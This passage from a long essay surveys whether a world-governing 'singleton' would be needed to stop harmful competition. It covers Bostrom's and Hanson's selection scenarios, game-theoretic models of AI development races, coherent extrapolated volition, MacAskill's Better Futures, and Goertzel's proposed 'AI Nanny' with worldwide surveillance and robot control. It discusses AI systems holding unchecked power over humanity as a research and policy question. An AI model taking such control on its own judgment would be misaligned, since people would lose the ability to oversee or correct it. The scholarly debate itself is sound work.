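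Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, keep better track of key materials and equipment, and fund ways of detecting disease outbreaks sooner. None of these measures requires a singleton, but he warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers and that the protection might be temporary.

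## Which competitive pressures would require one

Competition between actors could make the world develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, even if nobody ever uses a weapon that could devastate civilisation. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future. The result has to differ greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have done if they could have set the world's course deliberately before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied does not count, since they might have agreed to it. Neither does competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

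Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived as a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band that refused to farm could have kept its way of life only until its neighbours wanted the land. Stopping the process would have taken worldwide coordination, which Stone Age technology did not allow.

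Competition seems weaker today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi argues that nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules would make their economies more competitive. He gives two reasons why the freedom to make uncompetitive choices may not last. People can make such choices partly because they live far above subsistence, but if fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down. Technology also changes too quickly now for the practices best suited to one period to displace all the others, but they would have time to do so if technology stagnated.

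A singleton could ban or tax any practice that gives an unwelcome advantage, and no rival power would remain to benefit from continuing it.

### Selection against what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which technology and intelligence keep advancing while selection removes the things that people value. Both involve uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers. In the first, uploads find it cheaper to hire specialised mental modules than to do everything themselves. They outsource arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. An upload that keeps these abilities may enjoy using them, but it is less efficient and gradually falls behind those that outsource. The economy could end up full of structures that are more intricate than any human mind but not conscious, with great wealth and nobody to benefit from it.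 Bostrom objects to a world in which nothing has any experiences, not to machines replacing biological humans.

In the second future, workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work. Humour, love, games and art came from tendencies that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and these tendencies may not help in a different economy.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive just because they are useful as signals. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a fit peacock can support one, and people may write poetry or give parties partly for similar reasons. But many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce by copying. Auditors could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, much as lenders now look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. And some signals have little value in themselves. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl people in the American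 Northwest, for instance, competed by destroying their wealth in public.

Nothing like this has happened yet because humans are badly adapted to present conditions, in the sense that we have far fewer children than we could. Few men, for example, donate to sperm banks as often as possible. Children also take more than a decade to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom suggests that their numbers could double within days. At one doubling every ten days, a single upload would become about 97 billion in a year. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to make frequent copies.

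Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to try to prevent fitness-maximising agents from appearing, by checking every copy for errors. But new traits can also come from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. Some people alive today would probably be glad to make many copies of themselves and give up leisure, so the society would also have to get rid of them somehow. He therefore prefers the second remedy, which is to change what is rewarded by modifying the fitness function, which relates an agent's traits to its success in reproducing. For example, a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of minds people value. Firms would still outsource the tasks where it helped most. Unconscious machines could also stay, and might even be useful if they produced more resources than they took.

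People who value conscious minds could in principle pay for them without any government. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail. More productive agents might rob the others or get laws passed in their favour. The values of the original population might change over many generations. And the survival of conscious minds into the distant future is a public good, so each person has a reason to let others pay for it.

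A single country could adopt Bostrom's taxes and subsidies, but it would then grow more slowly than countries that did not. In an invented example, two countries start with equal wealth, and one accepts growth of 2 per cent a year instead of 3 per cent to protect what its people value. After a century it would hold 27 per cent of their combined wealth, and after five centuries less than 1 per cent. Selection among countries would therefore favour those without the policy. Leaders who foresaw this might abandon the policy long before their country fell behind. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no competitors to fall behind.

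The argument depends on the sacrifice being permanent. If the country in the example had given up a tenth of its wealth once and then grown at the same rate as its rival, it would have kept 47 per cent of the total indefinitely. Nobody knows which case is more realistic for consciousness or leisure. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume that either of his futures is the default, or to assume the opposite. He also warns that a singleton would increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent.

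### A race for unclaimed space

The same kind of selection could operate among colonists in space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars. A seed that reaches an empty oasis grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, particularly against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. The colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony decides how long to stay, how many seeds to launch and how fast to send them.

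Suppose that each colony at the frontier produced two new colonies on average. A colony could then give up some of this growth for speed, by launching seeds earlier or building faster ones, without its line dying out. Its descendants would reach the empty oases first. Others could later overtake them in the same way, until there was no spare growth left to convert into speed. In Hanson's stable outcome, therefore, only one seed from each oasis survives on average to found a new colony. If a society stopped to build something lasting, other colonists would take every oasis it might have wanted, even without a war.

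The title is a little misleading, because the colonists would leave much of the commons unused. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched, since those at the frontier would ignore resources that could not support rapid growth. One of his aims was to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight if aliens have ever colonised this region. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1 per cent of each star's light. Slower colonists might later use what the first wave had left, but he did not model them in any detail.

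Bostrom cites this model as predicting what would happen without a singleton, but the model doesn't justify so strong a claim. Hanson assumed that the colonies were independent and listed property rights and other forms of coordination as subjects for later work. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, raises a different doubt. Selection needs many generations, which Hanson's colonists have because they travel by short hops. The paper draws on a model in which settlers travel very long distances directly, so there are few generations and competition might lead them to behave differently.

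If the danger is real, a singleton would have to deal with it before the first ships left, because it could hardly catch them afterwards. Bostrom suggests that it could postpone colonisation until it was able to give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on.

### Racing to build AI

A race to build AI could be much shorter. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that are competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five variables:

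- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *μ* with equal probability.
- *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the teams' enmity towards one another, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is its capability and *s* is its level of precaution, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

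Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They first consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Every team then chooses the same level of safety and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

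If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. If every capability is public, only the best team's lead over the second-best, *Δ*, matters. The second team could win only by dropping its safety below the leader's safety *s* minus *Δ*, while staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. A close race is dangerous because the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

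The formulas give the following risks of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and all five are unlikely to be weak.

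Lower enmity always helps, but it may not be enough. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is 1, the risk for two teams stays at about 33 per cent even as enmity approaches zero. If a team became more cautious, a slightly weaker and less careful team would be more likely to win, so even a team that hardly minds losing has a reason not to slow down.

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims, none of which requires a singleton. The model is also favourable to a monopoly, because a single team would have no reason to accept any risk. A real monopoly might misjudge the danger or hurry for reasons other than competition.

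Later models support some of these results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed. But the result about information changes if competitors can watch and respond to each other.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time. They wrote soon after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. A safety threshold rises steadily but more slowly than the firms' maximum speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise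 with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together.

Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the firms kept pace with safety, their profits would grow by 5 per cent a year and they would face no risk. Both would therefore prefer permanent pacing if racing brought the equivalent of a constant disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year. Even then, one of them might break away to gain an advantage. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

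This is encouraging for people who want to avoid a singleton, because self-interest can restrain competitors without anyone enforcing an agreement. In the middle range, a credible public commitment to slow down might be enough. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a risk could be too low to restrain them and still be unacceptable to everyone else. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed.

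Secrecy also makes pacing harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how much risk they need to take, but they can't punish anyone for speeding up. The dynamic model seems closer to a race that lasts for years, which makes the case for transparency stronger than the 2013 paper alone suggests.

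*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a country that races is assumed to have a safety level of 0.85. If a disaster is worth 0, even a country certain to win by racing could expect only 0.85. Two evenly matched countries that both paused would each expect 1 − *W*/2, so racing can be worthwhile for them only if *W* is above 0.3. If the countries were unevenly matched, the one that was behind would be harder to persuade to accept a moratorium. With a 20 per cent chance of winning under a moratorium, it might be tempted to race once *W* was above about 0.19, while its rival would have no reason to race unless *W* was above 0.75.

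Both of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two, the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may take part in the race. Restraint between two competitors may not last if a third joins, especially one that thinks the risk is exaggerated.

### Alternatives to a singleton

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. Only the first, a world government, is clearly a singleton. It could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Independent powers could do the same through strong multilateral coordination. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors and live as they liked.

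In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to stop overfishing without a ruler. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced these rules themselves. States did something similar on a world scale when they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit ozone-damaging CFCs.

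These successes show that a coordination problem does not always need a central authority. But fishers in a small area can easily see who is in the wrong place, and a country could give up CFCs without becoming much weaker than its rivals. It would be harder to give up the most productive kind of worker or the best military AI. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to give two reasons even rational powers can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all.

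Private information is one obstacle to peaceful bargaining. Two states that agreed on who would probably win a war could divide whatever they were disputing in proportion to those odds, without fighting. But each knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. The United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy. Leaders also have no reliable way to prove how determined they are. Better lie detectors might help, as might cryptographic methods that prove a statement without revealing anything else. But technology could also make deception easier, and Assadi thinks we shouldn't be confident either way.

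The other problem is that states cannot firmly commit to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and it receives 60 per cent of the disputed resources. This makes it stronger, so it can demand more later. A company could go to court to enforce a deal, but no court can bind a sovereign state. States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, as some economists have proposed for climate treaties. They might even build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement automatically.

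The difficulty with such machines is that rivals would have to build them together. In 2015, a programming competition asked entrants to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winning program could report that an object was a nuclear weapon when it contained only a very small amount of fissile material. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping the real ones. Some writers expect AGIs, which could do almost all human work, to solve the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because AIs like today's might understand their own inner workings as little as we understand our brains.

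Coordination would be easier if people wanted the same things. Assadi suggests that they might if better evidence settled some of their political disagreements, or if moral views converged after long reflection. Greater wealth might also make people less willing to risk what they have in a conflict. All of this is possible, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Distance might protect communities in space in the same way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A community with unusual values could compete as hard as any other until it was safe, and only then start living as it wanted. It would avoid a permanent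 disadvantage by putting off its preferred way of life, provided that its values survived the wait.

However, defence protects only what a community already has. Bostrom distinguishes agents who lose their resources and die out from agents who survive while their share of the world shrinks. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because others will have used most of the universe for things of little value. Defence also doesn't help against a danger everyone shares, such as the AI disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

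The three cases therefore differ in how strongly they support a singleton. Controlling an AI race would require restraint from a few developers for perhaps a few years, which a treaty or even self-interest might achieve. Controlling a colonisation race would require rules that every group accepted before leaving and their descendants kept. Selection against what people value never stops, so any agreement to control it would have to bind every major power indefinitely, including those that could gain most by leaving. An agreement that strong might itself be a singleton, since Bostrom counts "a stable alliance of leading powers" as one. His claim that only a singleton could control evolution and Assadi's view that coordination might do so are therefore closer than they first appear.

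### The probability of an evolutionary future

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If someone put these probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the bound would be their product, 21 per cent. If they also thought there was a 20 per cent chance that humans would first go extinct or lose control to AI, the bound would fall to about 17 per cent.

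The second and third numbers are conditional. Distrust between great powers is one obstacle to a world government and would also hinder coordination, so anyone who imagines a future without a world government should probably be less hopeful about treaties than they would otherwise be. Assadi does not recommend any particular estimate, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires being very confident about at least some of these conditions. With equal numbers at each step, a person would have to be about 78 per cent confident in each of the three to lower the bound to 1 per cent.

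The product is a lower bound only for someone who accepts that an evolutionary future is certain once all three conditions are absent. Someone who thinks competition would often be too weak to decide the outcome, or might happen to favour what people wanted anyway, might put the chance of an evolutionary future in those circumstances at only 50 per cent. The 21 per cent would then contribute just 10.5 per cent, and the total could be lower than the supposed bound. If the assumption holds, the true probability could still be higher than the bound, because a world government might fail to use its powers or eventually collapse.

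### How bad an unchosen future would be

Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad, and notes that futurists disagree. He cites a debate about the quality of life in one such future, the society of uploads that Robin Hanson describes in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. The economist Bryan Caplan and the blogger Scott Alexander both replied to the book.

Competition could cause an existential catastrophe even if most lives were still worth living, by permanently and drastically reducing what humanity could have achieved. The researcher Allan Dafoe calls this possibility "value erosion". The best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one, and Assadi sees no reason to expect that whatever spreads most successfully will also be most worth having.

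Optimists can answer that evolution and competition produced much of what is good in the present world. Farming, for example, made life worse for the people who first took it up, but the modern world could not have existed without it, and most people today are wealthy, healthy, long-lived and literate compared with nearly everyone who has ever lived. This is a fair reply to the claim that unchosen changes always turn out badly. It is less reassuring about the future, because the improvement took thousands of years and nothing in the process guaranteed it.

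Whether competition would require a singleton depends largely on how it would change the minds that compete. Assadi suggests that digital workers might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either could make them more productive, but a life of such joy might be good and a life of such fear terrible. If Bostrom's unconscious modules were more productive still, competition would replace both kinds of worker with modules that experience nothing. Nobody yet knows which of these three outcomes competition would favour.

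Deliberate efforts to resist competitive pressures may also achieve little if those pressures are strong enough to shape the whole future. Assadi expects value erosion to be harder to reduce than more immediate risks. He thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising to promote than world government, because a world government that could stop unwanted competition could also impose a worse future than competition would have produced.

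## What would make a singleton benevolent

A singleton that was strong enough to stop competition could still make the world worse than competition would. To be good for the people it governs, and for those who come later, it would have to meet four requirements:

- Its aims must be good.
- It must be competent enough to achieve them without doing great harm by mistake.
- Its aims must stay good when nobody can oppose it.
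- It must have some way of finding and correcting its moral errors, including those its founders shared.

A singleton with decent aims, competence and stability could still do lasting harm if it cannot correct its mistakes. Suppose a world council wants everyone to be healthy, free and safe, runs the economy well, ends war and never becomes corrupt. Its founders assumed that software could not feel anything, so they wrote a charter that protects only biological humans, and they banned amendments so that no tyrant could weaken it. A century later, most workers are digital minds that are conscious and suffer, but they never complain because their designers made them that way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, warns that designers could create minds that never complain about servitude. It also points out that much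 past moral progress came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves.

The council's stability makes its mistake worse, because a less stable council might have moved away from it over time. Safeguards that keep a singleton's aims from changing can preserve bad aims as well as good ones.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an AI researcher at the institute now called MIRI, proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and take its aims from that.

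He distinguishes what people decide from what they want, which he calls their volition. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is really in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his decision but has not helped him. To find humanity's volition, the AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed, and predict how their wishes would change under four conditions:

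- They knew more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- They thought faster, or better. Someone with an elaborate plan might find a simpler one after another week of thought.
- They were more like the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would like to be rid of it, the AI would leave the murder out of his volition.
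- They had grown up farther together. People change one another through argument and company, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI would also estimate how reliable these predictions are. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree with a short-distance result as soon as he heard the explanation, but at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

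Finally, the AI would look for agreement among people's wishes. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should probably stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but should not fill people's lives with cheesecake. If its predictions were too uncertain, the AI would ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

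Yudkowsky revised the proposal within days of writing it. It had described both a way to choose humanity's future and a pleasant future to live in, and he decided that only the first should go into the original program. The procedure is therefore meant as a starting point that can replace itself. Its output might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or an orderly shutdown. In a mailing-list post, he explained that the collective volition would be the same process that decided what the AI's code should be, rather than something external that the AI tried to satisfy.

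His procedure is meant to allow for moral error. He objects to giving an AI a short list of principles because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed ten of them would disregard the rest. It might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty. Programmers who write such a list also tend to leave no way to correct it if it is wrong. Under his procedure, if people would predictably be horrified by a rule later, the AI would change it now. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) restates the idea as a system for discovering which goals we would want on reflection, instead of programming in a particular moral theory.

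Nobody knows how to build an AI that follows humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky himself considers it easier to choose an AI's aims than to design a framework for them that does not end up wiping out humanity. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the proposal's two main problems as the difficulty of implementing it and the possibility that human values may not converge. Even if designers could implement it perfectly, they would have to decide whose values to include.

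### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would start with all the humans alive at the time. To argue for this, he imagines intelligent terrorists who are writing an AI, sincerely fear making a mistake, and wonder what advice to give an atheist who is writing one too. Telling the atheist to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore them. They could advise him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the calculation, and the atheist would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow this advice himself.

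The argument works well against programmers who want to write their own creed into the AI, but less well as a reason to start only with living humans, because animals and future people can't advise the programmers. Yudkowsky answers that the first generation could vote to include others, such as chimpanzees. But those who benefit from an exclusion may not want to end it, even after long reflection.

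A majority could also use the procedure against a minority. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about fairness. The other 80 per cent would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds. They might even vote to remove the 20 per cent from the calculation. He calls this "a real possibility" under his proposal.

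A singleton could follow each person's extrapolated wish separately and forbid anyone to overrule it. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because it would leave no procedure for changing the rules between individuals, and so no way to undo the arrangement. A collective procedure, by contrast, could later decide to give everyone individual control. Starting with individual control would also require the programmers to define an individual, and settle how individuals may affect one another, correctly at the first attempt. Yudkowsky also worries that an AI that followed only a six-month-old's own volition might turn the infant into something other than an adult human, because the infant has no wish to become one.

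His safeguard against a bad majority is a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. The programmers could switch the project off at any time before the final launch, but they could not adjust the outcome to suit themselves. He would allow them perhaps three attempts at designing the procedure. Choosing among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he would consider anyone who needed that many attempts incompetent.

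The judge's job would be hard because a good future will probably contain something that shocks a good person today. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have doubted whether to end slavery if doing so would lead to it. A judge who rejects whatever is shocking would therefore block moral progress, but tolerating it might mean approving a disaster. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote down ten such questions for himself, he would get some wrong.

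The judge also decides only once. After the launch, the programmers would have no special role, and Yudkowsky thinks it would hurt people if the AI argued with them or even showed its reasoning. He wants them to develop their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for answers. But people who could not see the reasoning would struggle to tell a wise decision they disliked from a malfunction. He also guesses that the procedure's successor would contain a bill of rights that might bind every later system, even if humanity changed its mind. That would protect minorities, but it would also lock in any mistakes made in the first vote.

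### Whether their wishes would converge

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for expecting people's wishes to cohere. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which the procedure would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. Goodwill adds up, because people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well.

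Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would go far enough. People agree today on health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only people getting what they want will both build hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left in it, which the second would consider nearly worthless. People also agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Hardly anyone has reflected on morality for long, either, and people whose views are close now may end up very far apart after much more reflection.

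The difficulty remains whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, Forethought argues, the correct morality would probably strike most people as strange, and they might not want to follow it or even learn about it. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions and ways of reflecting have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who came to believe in maximising happiness could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

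Yudkowsky's procedure could still work despite many of these objections. He thinks humanity may need only "emergency first aid" from the AI, and that people's volitions are more likely to agree on a measure the more obviously necessary it is. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support a measure, even if it could not predict any single person's view. If humanity wanted nothing coherent, the project should stop. The objections are therefore much stronger against using the procedure to choose the best possible future than against using it to prevent extinction, which nearly everyone would presumably oppose however they reflected.

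### How far decent aims could fall short

A singleton that prevented disasters and made everyone comfortable might still waste most of the future's potential value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value from how good the future will be if we do. He illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, figures he describes as close to his own views. Making survival certain would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future after survival as good as possible would add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much.

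On the same figures, a singleton that made survival certain would do no good overall if its aims reduced the value of the surviving future from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, because the expected value would be 8 per cent with or without the singleton.

Nobody can measure these percentages. They depend on MacAskill's view that the best futures are a narrow target, so that a world without today's most obvious faults might still be much closer in value to the present than to the best we could achieve. Someone who thinks that free, healthy and happy lives for everyone would achieve most of what matters would put the 10 per cent far higher and find a well-meaning singleton much more attractive. MacAskill acknowledges that it is less clear how to improve the quality of the future than how to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he regards this as the strongest argument against his approach. His earlier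 book *What We Owe the Future* put the expected value of the future at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent after working through the arguments about convergence and trade.

A surprising number of readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. They expected the dictator, with superintelligent advisers, to discover what was truly valuable, come to care about it and bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that good advice works only on someone who wants it. Politicians today choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A dictator could do the same with AI advisers, perhaps by asking for guidance that never questioned a favoured religion or nation.

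Enormous wealth might not make a ruler generous either. It could in theory, because people soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves but can always help more people. But Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent return. A ruler might also never stop wanting more galaxies or more shrines.

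In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill says that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would probably still have them after reflecting. He also thinks people with total power are less likely to reflect well, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others. Wiblin adds that influential people stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas. This concern about reflection applies most directly to human rulers. An AI might not need equals to think clearly, but it could still start with the wrong moral views.

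### Trade between different values

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main hope is trade. If some people came to the correct moral view and were motivated to act on it, they might reach a mostly great future by bargaining with everyone else, even if they were a small minority. In their simplest example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved.

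Space could make the gains far larger. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar world, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as the universe can support. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get a future close to the best it could imagine, because the majority would have little use for the other galaxies.

A singleton could help with such bargains by enforcing them, since independent powers have no court to uphold their long-term agreements. But it could also make them impossible, because trade requires parties who each own something. A ruler that controls everything has nothing to gain by buying what it can take, so the minority would get its galaxies only if the ruler chose to respect its claim.

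Trade also works badly when people want the same thing for incompatible purposes. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must be recognisably human with those who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. The two groups could divide the galaxies between them, but they could not both have the final say over the whole, and a singleton would settle who does. Someone who thinks a world run by machines would be empty might also object to such a world existing anywhere.

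Forethought also lists threats as a problem. For example, a group could demand payment for not creating suffering minds, and paying would encourage others to make the same demand. A singleton could forbid such demands. The argument from trade therefore gives some support to an authority that protects property and prevents extortion, but very little to one that decides what everyone's resources are for.

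### A temporary guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would postpone the question of ultimate aims. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes an AI that would keep the world safe while people worked out how to create superintelligence well. This AI would be smarter than humans, perhaps by as much as humans are smarter than apes, but would not make itself dramatically smarter. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots.

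Its designers would give it these goals:

- not to change its own goals, or its intelligence quickly
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods
- to prevent any technology that would threaten its other goals
- not to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
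- to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals

Goertzel's case rests on four empirical claims and one value judgement. He thinks that nobody can stop technological progress, that it allows people to do more damage with less skill and money, and that humans will become less and less able to monitor it. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to transform the world for the better. He considers a permanent restriction on new technology undesirable, so the nanny must be temporary. He says part of him rebels against the idea of a nanny, and compares it to government, which he sees as offensive but necessary.

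The claim that a nanny would be easier to build than a fully friendly AI is doubtful. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's view that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself, which the nanny would avoid doing. That helps with stability, but its designers would still have to describe its aims correctly and make sure it had learned what they meant. Goertzel agrees that nobody can specify the goals precisely, and that the nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to listen. He would want experience with it before giving it much power, and thinks it should be judged against the alternatives.

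The goals could also conflict when the nanny is due to hand over control. It must prevent technologies that threaten its control, but must eventually hand over to one. It must respect a strong majority, but people who had lived safely for 200 years might oppose the handover. And it must choose a successor more intelligent than itself, although its creators built it because nobody knew how to judge whether such a machine was safe. Goertzel's instructions do not mention the successor's values.

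Goertzel expected the first advanced AIs to have explicit goals that engineers could write into them. He conceded that this might be harder if designers had only a weak understanding of how the system represented things, which better describes today's leading models. Designers could not check such a system's goals just by reading them, yet its restraint would have to last for two centuries.

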